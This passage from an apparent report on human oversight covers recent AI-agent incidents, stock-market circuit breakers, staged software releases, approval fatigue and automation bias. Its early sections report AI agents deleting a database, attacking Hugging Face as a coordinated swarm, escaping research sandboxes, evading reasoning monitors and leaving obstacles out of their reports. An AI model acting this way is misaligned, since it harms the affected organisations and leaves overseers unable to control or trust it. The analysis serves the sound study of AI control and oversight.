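| Replit | July 2025 | July 2025 | One live database | The user | Nothing stopped the deletion; the user restored the data |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | One agent and one statistics portal | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | Nobody intervened during the breach; the agency closed the portal on 15 September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | By 16 July at Hugging Face; 20 July at OpenAI | About 700 agents | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Many runs ended on 12 July; Hugging Face contained the attack |
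| AISI exercise | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | AISI's security team | The maintainer rejected the code; AISI ended the runs |

Dubach writes in a personal blog that Hugging Face decided on 13 July to cut off the agents. OpenAI's staff did not yet know that an attack was under way, so their ability to switch off the agents made no difference.

### What these tests say about ordinary use

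AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its runs, but the rate among agents in offices may differ. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible within the rules. The runs were also not independent, because some agents used accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left behind.

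OpenAI's test had similar limitations. In preliminary experiments after the attack, the company found that its production software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. It also found that its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI. A hundredfold reduction in the rate would also leave the number of incidents unchanged if ordinary users ran 100 times as many comparable tasks.

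This kind of failure also occurs outside hacking tests. Lemkin was using a commercial product for its intended purpose. The Medicare agent was doing routine research, although it lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Dividing that number by the billions of runs it reviewed would not give a reliable rate, because one run can affect several organisations and the review may have missed incidents. But even if only one run in ten million were harmful, a billion runs would include about 100 harmful ones.

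The rate can also change with each new model. AISI (2026) later found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Black swans or foreseeable failures?

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led other agents away from their goals. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it was "an absolutely wild incident".

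The attack still does not fit Taleb's definition well, because past events pointed to it. Agents at OpenAI had already encountered impossible tasks, exchanged messages and reached the internet in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR had already recorded 44 cases of agents from leading AI companies going against their users' wishes, escaping from tests or fabricating results.

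Some people at OpenAI had seen the warning signs, but those who could have acted on them did not understand their importance. Aven describes a similar type of black swan, which only other people know about. The attack surprised Hugging Face more, as it could not see what happened in OpenAI's tests.

AISI had considered the risk of giving agents open internet access and accepted it for earlier models. It acknowledges that it was too slow to revisit this decision as models became more capable. Newer models could be unsafe even if older ones had caused no problems.

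The scale of the Hugging Face attack was harder to foresee. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. A careful engineer might have listed an agent reaching the internet as a hazard without imagining that 700 agents would cooperate. But none of the four incidents had the extreme impact that Taleb's definition of a black swan requires, so they are grey swans at most. They are better evidence of how a disaster could begin than of how severe it would be.

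V. Anantha Nageswaran, chief economic adviser to the Indian government, argues in Mint that agents fail in ways nobody can list in advance, so the burden of proof should fall on those who want to deploy them. He relies on *Agents of Chaos* and says that nobody predicted the failures it reports, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes. *Agents of Chaos* describes its method as well suited to finding "unknown unknowns", but its researchers deliberately tried impersonation, resource exhaustion and other familiar kinds of attack. Nageswaran's conclusion does not depend on the stronger claim, because if companies miss even foreseeable failures, that is also a reason to demand evidence before deployment.

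### Pauses in training and release

AI developers paused some of their own work in 2026. Such a pause is a human check on a system's development. It usually comes too late to affect the incident that prompted it, but it can give people time to prevent another.

On 20 July, OpenAI began blocking ExploitGym from running. By 25 July, it had also stopped training and using the internal model that led the attack, along with models derived from it. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. The pause in this stage of training, which rewards successful behaviour, lasted two weeks, and OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned training runs stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and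 work on customer products continued.

OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of agents try to escape its research systems, and some reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws. These escapes are good evidence that the pause was worthwhile, since they show that agents could still get out more than two months after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

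OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. Outsiders had little opportunity to judge that decision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

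In late September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying "within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead.

It is unclear how much safer the replacement is. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety document, which compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the previous public version. The two performed similarly on most tests of whether they behave as intended. But the new model was harder to supervise, because it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work and, in some tests, was better at evading programs that monitor its written reasoning.

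Anthropic took narrower measures. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported on 24 November that the company had delayed a stage of training to strengthen safety and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Neither company had announced a general halt, and by late November OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models and releasing new products.

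OpenAI has committed to slowing or stopping work on any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard, though the company itself decides when a system's safeguards are insufficient. Its staff had the authority to stop the ExploitGym run on 27 June, but they misinterpreted the alert.

### The dispute over agent swarms

The Hugging Face attack also raised the question of whether developers should run large groups of agents, or swarms, at all. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will not swarm and escape their tests. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents.

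One objection to swarms is that people cannot keep up with them. The agents in the July attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly one every six seconds. An article in Mondaq argues that the most advanced agents already work too fast, and interact with too many other systems, for people to understand them in time. It proposes that other programs monitor the agents and report to people. This could help, but a monitor built on the same model might share the agents' faults, just as the backup computer on Ariane 5 had the same fault as the main one.

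OpenAI, which trains its models to work in groups, replies that communication between agents is not inherently a problem. Its official collaboration tool lets a model start a few helper agents and divide a task among them to finish faster. In the July attack, agents with separate tasks used a channel that nobody had meant to provide. If that was the main problem, developers could close such channels and monitor the approved ones.

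OpenAI's own findings weaken this reply. The company believes agents started to improvise communication channels partly because training with the official tool had rewarded cooperation. During one training run for the model that led the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the rate of the more serious kind rose sharply.

Unsafe practices can spread even in small groups, as Shapira and colleagues found when they placed their agents in one group of four and one of two. But smaller groups limit how far a failure can spread. If the 1,200 agents in the earlier example worked in isolated groups of ten, the average number to get past their limits would fall from about 840 to about 12. This reduction depends on the groups being isolated, and OpenAI meant to isolate its agents but did not fully do so.

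## Automatic pauses and delays

An automatic pause can stop a system that fails too quickly for anyone to intervene. The pause's designers decide in advance what will trigger it, so a computer only has to apply their rule, which it can do in milliseconds. People can then take over, if the pause lasts long enough for them to find out what is wrong.

Stock exchanges have used automatic pauses in trading, called circuit breakers, for decades. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, traces them to Black Monday in October 1987, when the Dow Jones share index lost more than 20%. Regulators wanted investors to have time to gather information instead of trading in a panic.

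### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. SEC staff wrote the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. Much of the report concerns the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000 that day.

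1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned.
2. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. It took no account of price or time.
3. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very often and hold little for long, absorbed the early sales along with other buyers. Some traders bought E-minis and sold shares at the same time, which carried the selling pressure into the share market.
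4. Buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then.
5. At that moment, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.
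6. Many individual shares continued to fall. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

The 9% rule used trading volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. That is reasonable on an ordinary day, but volume also rises when traders buy contracts only to sell them again seconds later. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) report in *The Flash Crash* that volume per minute during the crash and recovery was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. A program that sells a fixed share of volume would sell nearly eight times as fast at that volume, even if the buyers were leaving.

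The planned sale of 75,000 contracts was only about 1.5% of the 5.1 million E-minis traded that day, but that share understates its potential to cause a crash. More than a third of the day's volume came from high-frequency traders and market makers, who aim to end the day owning almost nothing, so somebody else had to be willing to keep the contracts. According to the official report, no trader had changed its E-mini position by as much in a single day that year.

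### What the five-second pause achieved

The E-mini fell 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the pause and rose 6.4% in the 23 minutes after it. The official report gives the order of events but does not show what would have happened without the pause. Prices might have recovered anyway, because a sudden fall attracts bargain hunters.

CME Group, which runs the exchange, compared the E-mini with an equivalent product in the share market. The two moved almost together until the pause. Then the E-mini stopped falling, while the other product, which had no such pause, kept falling steeply. This is better evidence than the timing alone, since both products were responding to the same news. But CME was defending its own safeguard, and one afternoon is a very small sample. The same rule paused trading at least 77 times across CME's markets in 2010, so researchers should be able to study many pauses.

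Kirilenko and colleagues found that the large sellers were still selling heavily as the recovery began, so if the pause helped, it probably did so by giving buyers a chance to return. It can hardly have let people make an informed decision, because a person can react in five seconds but can't find out why a market is collapsing.

The researchers also examined whether high-frequency traders had caused the crash. They identified 16 such accounts and compared their behaviour on 6 May with that of the previous three days. These traders barely changed how they adjusted their holdings as prices fell. Their combined position rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts, whereas long-term sellers sold 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute around the bottom of the crash. High-frequency traders could not have absorbed that much, and Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these traders did not cause the crash.

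Fast traders made the crash worse, but their programs seem to have done so by behaving much as they always did, rather than by overreacting, as is usually claimed. On ordinary days, these programs often take the last hundred or so contracts available at a given price, just before the price moves. This costs slower traders a little, and so gives market makers a reason to hold smaller inventories. In a falling market, the same behaviour removes the last buy orders and speeds up the fall.

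Kirilenko and colleagues favour short trading pauses. In continuous trading, a program gains by being first. If an exchange stops trading, collects orders and restarts with an auction, speed matters less and buyers have time to arrive. The proposal is sensible, but the researchers could not directly measure the cost that fast traders impose on market makers, because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data. They also doubt that anyone will ever independently check their results.

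### Halts for single shares and whole markets

Five weeks after the Flash Crash, the SEC (2010) approved a five-minute trading pause for individual shares whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes. The SEC initially applied it to companies in the S&P 500.

Under this rule, a single mistaken trade at an absurd price could halt a share that was trading normally, as the law firm Cooley notes in *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*. In May 2012, the SEC approved a replacement called "limit up-limit down", which blocks trades outside a price band that moves with the market. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* introduces the replacement to investors.

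For large companies, the price band was 5% either side of a reference price based on the previous five minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. For most other shares it was 10%, and both figures doubled near the opening and close of trading. If a large company's reference price was $100, for example, a mistaken sale at $60 could not go through, so it could not set off a halt by itself. But if trading inside the band was impossible for more than 15 seconds, the exchange paused trading in the share for five minutes.

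A separate rule stops trading across the whole share market when the S&P 500 falls far enough from the previous day's close. The investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* lists the current thresholds as falls of 7%, 13% and 20%.

| Rule | Trigger | What stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME's pause in the Flash Crash | Danger of a cascade of falling prices | One futures contract | 5 seconds |
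| Single-share pause of 2010 | A 10% move within five minutes | One share | 5 minutes |
| Limit up-limit down | Over 15 seconds without trading inside the band | One share | 5 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, levels 1 and 2 | A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. | All shares | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | A fall of 20% at any time | All shares | Rest of the day |

The market-wide trading halt did not take effect during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Between 1988 and the start of 2020, it took effect only once, in October 1997. Under today's thresholds, a fall as large as the Flash Crash would stop trading.

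### Selling before the halt

A drawback of publishing the threshold is that traders can anticipate a halt. Investors who still hold shares when the halt begins cannot sell them if bad news arrives during it, so some sell early. The price then has to fall far enough to attract buyers willing to hold the shares through the halt, which brings the price closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

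*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model of the same market with and without a trading halt. In the model, the halt generally lowers share prices. As the market approaches the threshold for a halt, prices become much more volatile, trading increases and large falls become more likely than large rises.

Higher volatility makes the index much more likely to reach the threshold. Suppose that the index is one percentage point above the threshold and moves as a random walk, with a standard deviation of half a point over the next hour. It has about a 5% chance of touching the threshold within the hour. If nervous selling doubles the standard deviation to one point, the chance rises to about 32%.

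Chen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in E-mini trading between 2013 and 2020. They measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment, which let them use ordinary trading days, since halts are rare. Volatility, trading volume and the tendency towards large falls all increased as the distance shrank, and volatility rose faster close to the threshold. A market near its threshold has also just fallen sharply, so a test like this has to separate the effect of a nearby halt from the effect of a bad day. The faster rise in volatility near the threshold fits the model, but it is less direct evidence than seeing the same day with no halt in place.

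In the model, whether a halt is harmful depends on why people trade. A halt leaves investors worse off if they trade mainly to share risks, because it prevents useful trades, but it can leave them better off if much of the trading is irrational speculation. Regulators would have to know which kind of trading dominates in a crisis, and they cannot tell from prices alone.

Research on price limits is also divided. A price limit forbids trades beyond a certain price but lets trading continue within it. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits in the Chinese Stock Markets* (2015) finds no consensus among earlier studies. Researchers had reported a magnet effect in 439 Taiwanese shares and in the Korean market, but a study of US Treasury bond futures found that prices tended to reverse near the limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets*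 (2018) concludes that limits have a calming effect in those markets. Price limits are milder than halts because investors can often still trade, so these results are only a rough guide to the effects of halts.

### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the previous year. A 5% fall triggered it. The market fell that far on 4 and 7 January, two of the rule's first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it.

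Two recent studies judge China's market-wide circuit breakers a failure. Hu and Ming (2025), in *When Do Circuit Breakers Stabilize Markets?*, used frequent readings of an index of 300 large Chinese companies and found that the trading halts significantly increased volatility. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to new information and contributed to speculation, and they also found signs of the magnet effect.

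Both studies rest on two halts in a single week. Halts happen only on turbulent days, so volatility would probably have been high even without them. The case is much better evidence against that threshold than against circuit breakers in general. Chinese share prices normally move more than American ones, yet China chose a tighter limit. If a market's daily movements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5%, it closes down 5% or more about six times a year, compared with almost never if the standard deviation is 1%.

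Hu and Ming also built a model, in which halts reduced volatility when shocks were mild but increased it in severe crises, the events that people most want halts to control. This result depends on assumptions about how traders behave, and there have been too few real crises to test it properly.

The American halt was first seriously tested in March 2020, when the S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold four times in ten days at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Hui Chen, an economist who helped develop the magnet-effect model, examined the data and told Vereckey he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices neared the threshold. He thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

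This suggests that the four halts were unnecessary, though it does not show that they did damage. Prices were falling because of real and alarming news, and a 15-minute pause could not change that. Even if trading was orderly before a halt, it might have become disorderly a few minutes later. The American rule also survived a severe shock, whereas the Chinese authorities had to abandon theirs.

### Delays of 350 microseconds

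A delay can slow a system without stopping it. In 2016, the US stock exchange IEX began sending messages through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second), to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. If one trader learns of a price change 200 microseconds before everyone else, this delay can remove the chance to profit from it, provided that the exchange can update its own prices in the meantime.

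The delay is too short to allow a human check, because a person needs about one second to react, nearly 3,000 times as long. The cable can only change how machines interact with each other.

Johnson (2017) wrote in *To slow, or not to slow?* that nobody knew whether adding delays to trading would calm the wider market or destabilise it. US shares trade on many connected exchanges, and programs on each respond to prices from the others. Johnson warns that delays can produce false signals. If trades happen one after another but are reported together, a program that relies on those reports detects a sudden burst of activity. It may respond with orders that move the price.

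Johnson's evidence is half a second of trading in one stock, Suncor. Three bunches of delayed price reports arrived during that time, each followed a few milliseconds later by a change in how the price moved. Its trend changed after the first, it fluctuated sharply after the second, and it collapsed after the third. The timing suggests a link, but Johnson offers it as an illustration, not as proof that the delays caused the movements.

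The example also predates IEX's cable, and its delays were accidental. A fixed delay moves every message back by the same amount, so it would not bunch messages together by itself. But it would make one exchange's prices slightly older than those elsewhere, and Johnson asks what happens when many exchanges add different delays. To find out, researchers would need records accurate to the microsecond, which he says most of them can't afford.

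### Releasing software in stages

Software companies can build a pause into their normal routine by releasing updates in stages. A company sends an update to a few machines, waits, and sends it to more only if the first ones keep working. Unlike a circuit breaker, a staged release does not require anybody to predict what the failure will look like, because the update stops by default.

CrowdStrike, an American computer-security company, showed what can happen without this step. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its Falcon software. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that it withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but about 8.5 million machines had already been affected. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives that figure, which comes from Microsoft, and notes that it was less than 1% of all Windows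 devices. But the affected machines included computers at hospitals and airlines, and many kept crashing and restarting.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. Falcon watches for signs of an attack by comparing activity on the computer with patterns that the company sends out. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because in every test and in the first real updates the last field was a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never tried to look up the missing value.

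One of the patterns sent on 19 July specified what to look for in the 21st field. The program tried to read a value that was not there, read memory it should not have read, and crashed. Because this part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed too. CrowdStrike had an automatic checker for new patterns, but it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

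CrowdStrike tested new versions of the Falcon program extensively, but it treated the patterns as data, not code, and did not release them in stages. Afterwards, it began sending new patterns first to a small "canary" group of machines, then to successively larger groups. It collects data from each group for a time before moving to the next, and can reverse the update if problems appear. Customers can now also choose when and where to accept new patterns.

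If CrowdStrike had stopped the update after it reached 1% of the machines that crashed, the outage would have affected 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike's analysis describes these measures but gives no results from using them, so how much they help in practice is uncertain.

Staging works less well for rare faults, because they can easily fail to appear in a small group of machines. With 1,000 test machines, a fault that affects one machine in 100 will almost certainly appear. The chance falls to about 63% if the fault affects one in 1,000, and to about 10% if it affects one in 10,000. But a fault that rare would crash only about 850 of 8.5 million machines.

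Dormant faults are more dangerous because a staged release can miss them. The mismatch between 20 and 21 values was present for months without crashing anything, so a staged release of the February version could have shown no problems. A later update activated the fault and caused the crash. A company therefore has to stage every kind of change that can affect the program, including changes that seem too minor to need it.

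The main argument against staging is that it delays protection. Security companies send out new patterns quickly because attackers move quickly, and machines in the last ring stay unprotected for longer. That argument was weak in this case because, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and that could presumably have waited a few hours.

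### Setting the terms of a pause

A pause triggered by a price threshold is easy to understand, but either a panic or a sensible response to terrible news can set it off. Chen would prefer regulators to look for direct signs of disorder. In the Flash Crash, for example, buy orders in the E-mini had almost vanished before the pause. A trigger based on missing buyers might have paused trading earlier that day, and might not have paused it in March 2020. It would need testing against ordinary days, when buy orders can disappear for a moment without harm.

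The right length for a halt depends on who has to respond. Programs can place new orders within five seconds, but a broker who must ask clients for instructions or more money needs minutes at least. A longer halt gives people more time to think, but it also traps investors for longer, which gives them more reason to sell before it starts. Even 15 minutes is short compared with some crashes. Sornette's *Critical Market Crashes* points out that the largest falls build up over several days, and that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 but also some of the largest losses. These three cases suggest that halts offer limited protection against a long decline, but they cannot show that the rules caused the losses.

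The scope of a pause is harder to get right in a connected market. CME's pause covered one futures contract, and many individual shares fell further while that contract was already recovering. Halting shares one by one makes it hard for traders to value a fund that owns 500 companies when some of those shares are not trading. This happened on 24 August 2015, when a broad fall in prices set off many separate halts. A market-wide halt avoids this problem, but it also stops people who have good reasons to trade.

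A person or a rule must also decide when to restart. Most halts in American share trading end after a fixed time, whether or not the cause has gone away. This is predictable, and it prevents officials from keeping a market closed for convenience. A staged release is stricter, because the company needs evidence from one ring before moving to the next. But the company judges that evidence itself, as AI developers did when they ended their training pauses in 2026.

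A pause in one system can cause trouble in others that continue to run. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains that the United States has no market-wide halt for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on shares or other assets. Some futures exchanges stop when the share market does, but no common rule covers them all. If a derivative keeps trading while trading in the underlying shares is halted, its traders lose the share prices they normally rely on, and investors who cannot sell their shares may sell the derivative instead. Software updates are usually easier to pause, because computers that have not yet received one can keep running the old version.

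## Human approval before an action

An approval gate holds an action until a person approves it, so the person does not have to react faster than a failure spreads. A reviewer can also refuse an action that no preset rule describes, which an automatic pause cannot do. But reviewers approve many harmful actions, partly because almost everything they see is harmless.

### What a reviewer needs

An approval request may not include the information that shows the action is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose user wants it to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. Several steps later, it asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and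 the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

A short request can also be hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) mentions a one-line command that runs a set-up script. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. To judge it properly, the reviewer would have to open the script and have the time and knowledge to understand it.

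The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that some organisations include a person only to meet a formal requirement, in a system whose designers never meant to respect that person's judgement. By contrast, the software maintainer who rejected an agent's malicious code in AISI's exercise had full control over what entered the project.

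Finally, the system has to enforce the person's decision. Replit's system did not do this when its agent deleted a database during a code freeze. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents tend to look for another route after a refusal, so blocking one command may not be enough. The system also has to check that the action it carries out is the one the person approved, in case the agent has changed the details since.

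### Why most stops are false alarms

Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and that a reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions but wrongly stops 2% of the rest. In a million actions, 100 are harmful and the reviewer stops 80 of them. The reviewer also stops 2% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or 19,998. The share of stops that prevent harm is

80 ÷ (80 + 19,998) ≈ 1/251.

So only about 1 stop in 250 prevents harm, and 20 harmful actions still get through.

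Catching more harmful actions barely changes the share of stops that prevent harm. Even a reviewer who caught all 100 harmful actions would be wrong in 200 stops out of 201. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the reviewer wrongly stopped only 0.1% of harmless actions, about 1 stop in 14 would prevent harm.

The people waiting for approval will mostly see the gate as a source of mistakes, and they may press the reviewer to be less strict. Suppose the reviewer then halves the false alarm rate to 1% but catches only 60% of harmful actions. About 1 stop in 170 now prevents harm, so the reviewer's record looks better, but 40 harmful actions get through instead of 20.

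### How rarity lowers attention

Experiments on visual search suggest that reviewers become less alert when harmful actions are rare, but the calculation assumes that their alertness stays the same. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

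One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. They may also demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Training does not remove the problem, since researchers have found it in radiologists and airport screeners too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the image they had not looked at.

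Reading an agent's commands is different from searching an X-ray image, so the size of the effect may differ. But in the example above, harmful actions are 100 times rarer than the rarest targets in Wolfe's experiment.

### Approval fatigue

Coding agents provide more direct evidence, because they can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it works.

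Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

These approval rates do not prove that people had stopped reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of actions if only 1 in 10,000 were harmful. An experiment in the same post is better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

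With a catch rate of 13.6% and false alarms still at 2%, only about 1 stop in 1,500 would prevent harm. The real figure may be better, because the testers were in a test environment and had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

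Independent studies also find that many people approve actions without reading closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully checked most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said this. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the requests they did receive.

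Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly. The survey relied on developers' own accounts, and its sample was not representative.

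A much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), found that only 3 of its 16 participants read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust in the agent. If so, it would be a mistake for a company to treat high approval rates as a sign of trust and loosen its controls.

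### Automation bias

Automation bias, as well as tiredness, can lead people to approve bad actions. It is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough independent checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and they did worse at monitoring than people without it. They also followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted it.

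People can still do better with a machine's help than without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

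The average combines very different cases. When people were better than the AI on their own, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one experiment, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people managed 55%, and together they reached 69%, so people overruled the AI too often when it was right. In bird classification, the AI scored 73%, people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

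The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When they created something, such as text or an image, it did better by 0.19. This gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Approving an action is a choice between fixed options, so it belongs with the tasks where the combination did worse.

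Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 420 papers on generative AI and found that combining people and AI led to a loss of 0.35 compared with the better of the two alone. This figure is less certain than the earlier one because AI agents did almost all of the review and the researchers checked only small samples of the work. They also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

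These experiments mostly measured average performance, but the main purpose of an approval gate is to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a reviewer spoils ten good decisions in a thousand, at a small cost each time, and blocks one that would have bankrupted the firm. The reviewer has made decisions less accurate on average but has still saved the firm. The experiments are therefore good evidence against using people to improve a system that already outperforms them, but much weaker evidence against using people to block rare disasters, provided that reviewers can recognise such disasters.

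### Oversight as a legal requirement

Many governments require a person to oversee automated decisions. The legal scholar Ben Green criticised this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. In his view, the policies do harm because they make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the results. The blame can fall instead on the official who approved a decision, even if that person had no realistic chance of correcting it.

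Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. Green makes a strong case against treating a reviewer's presence as proof of safety. But removing the reviewer and changing nothing else would leave a faulty algorithm with no check on it.

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law of this kind. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

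- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

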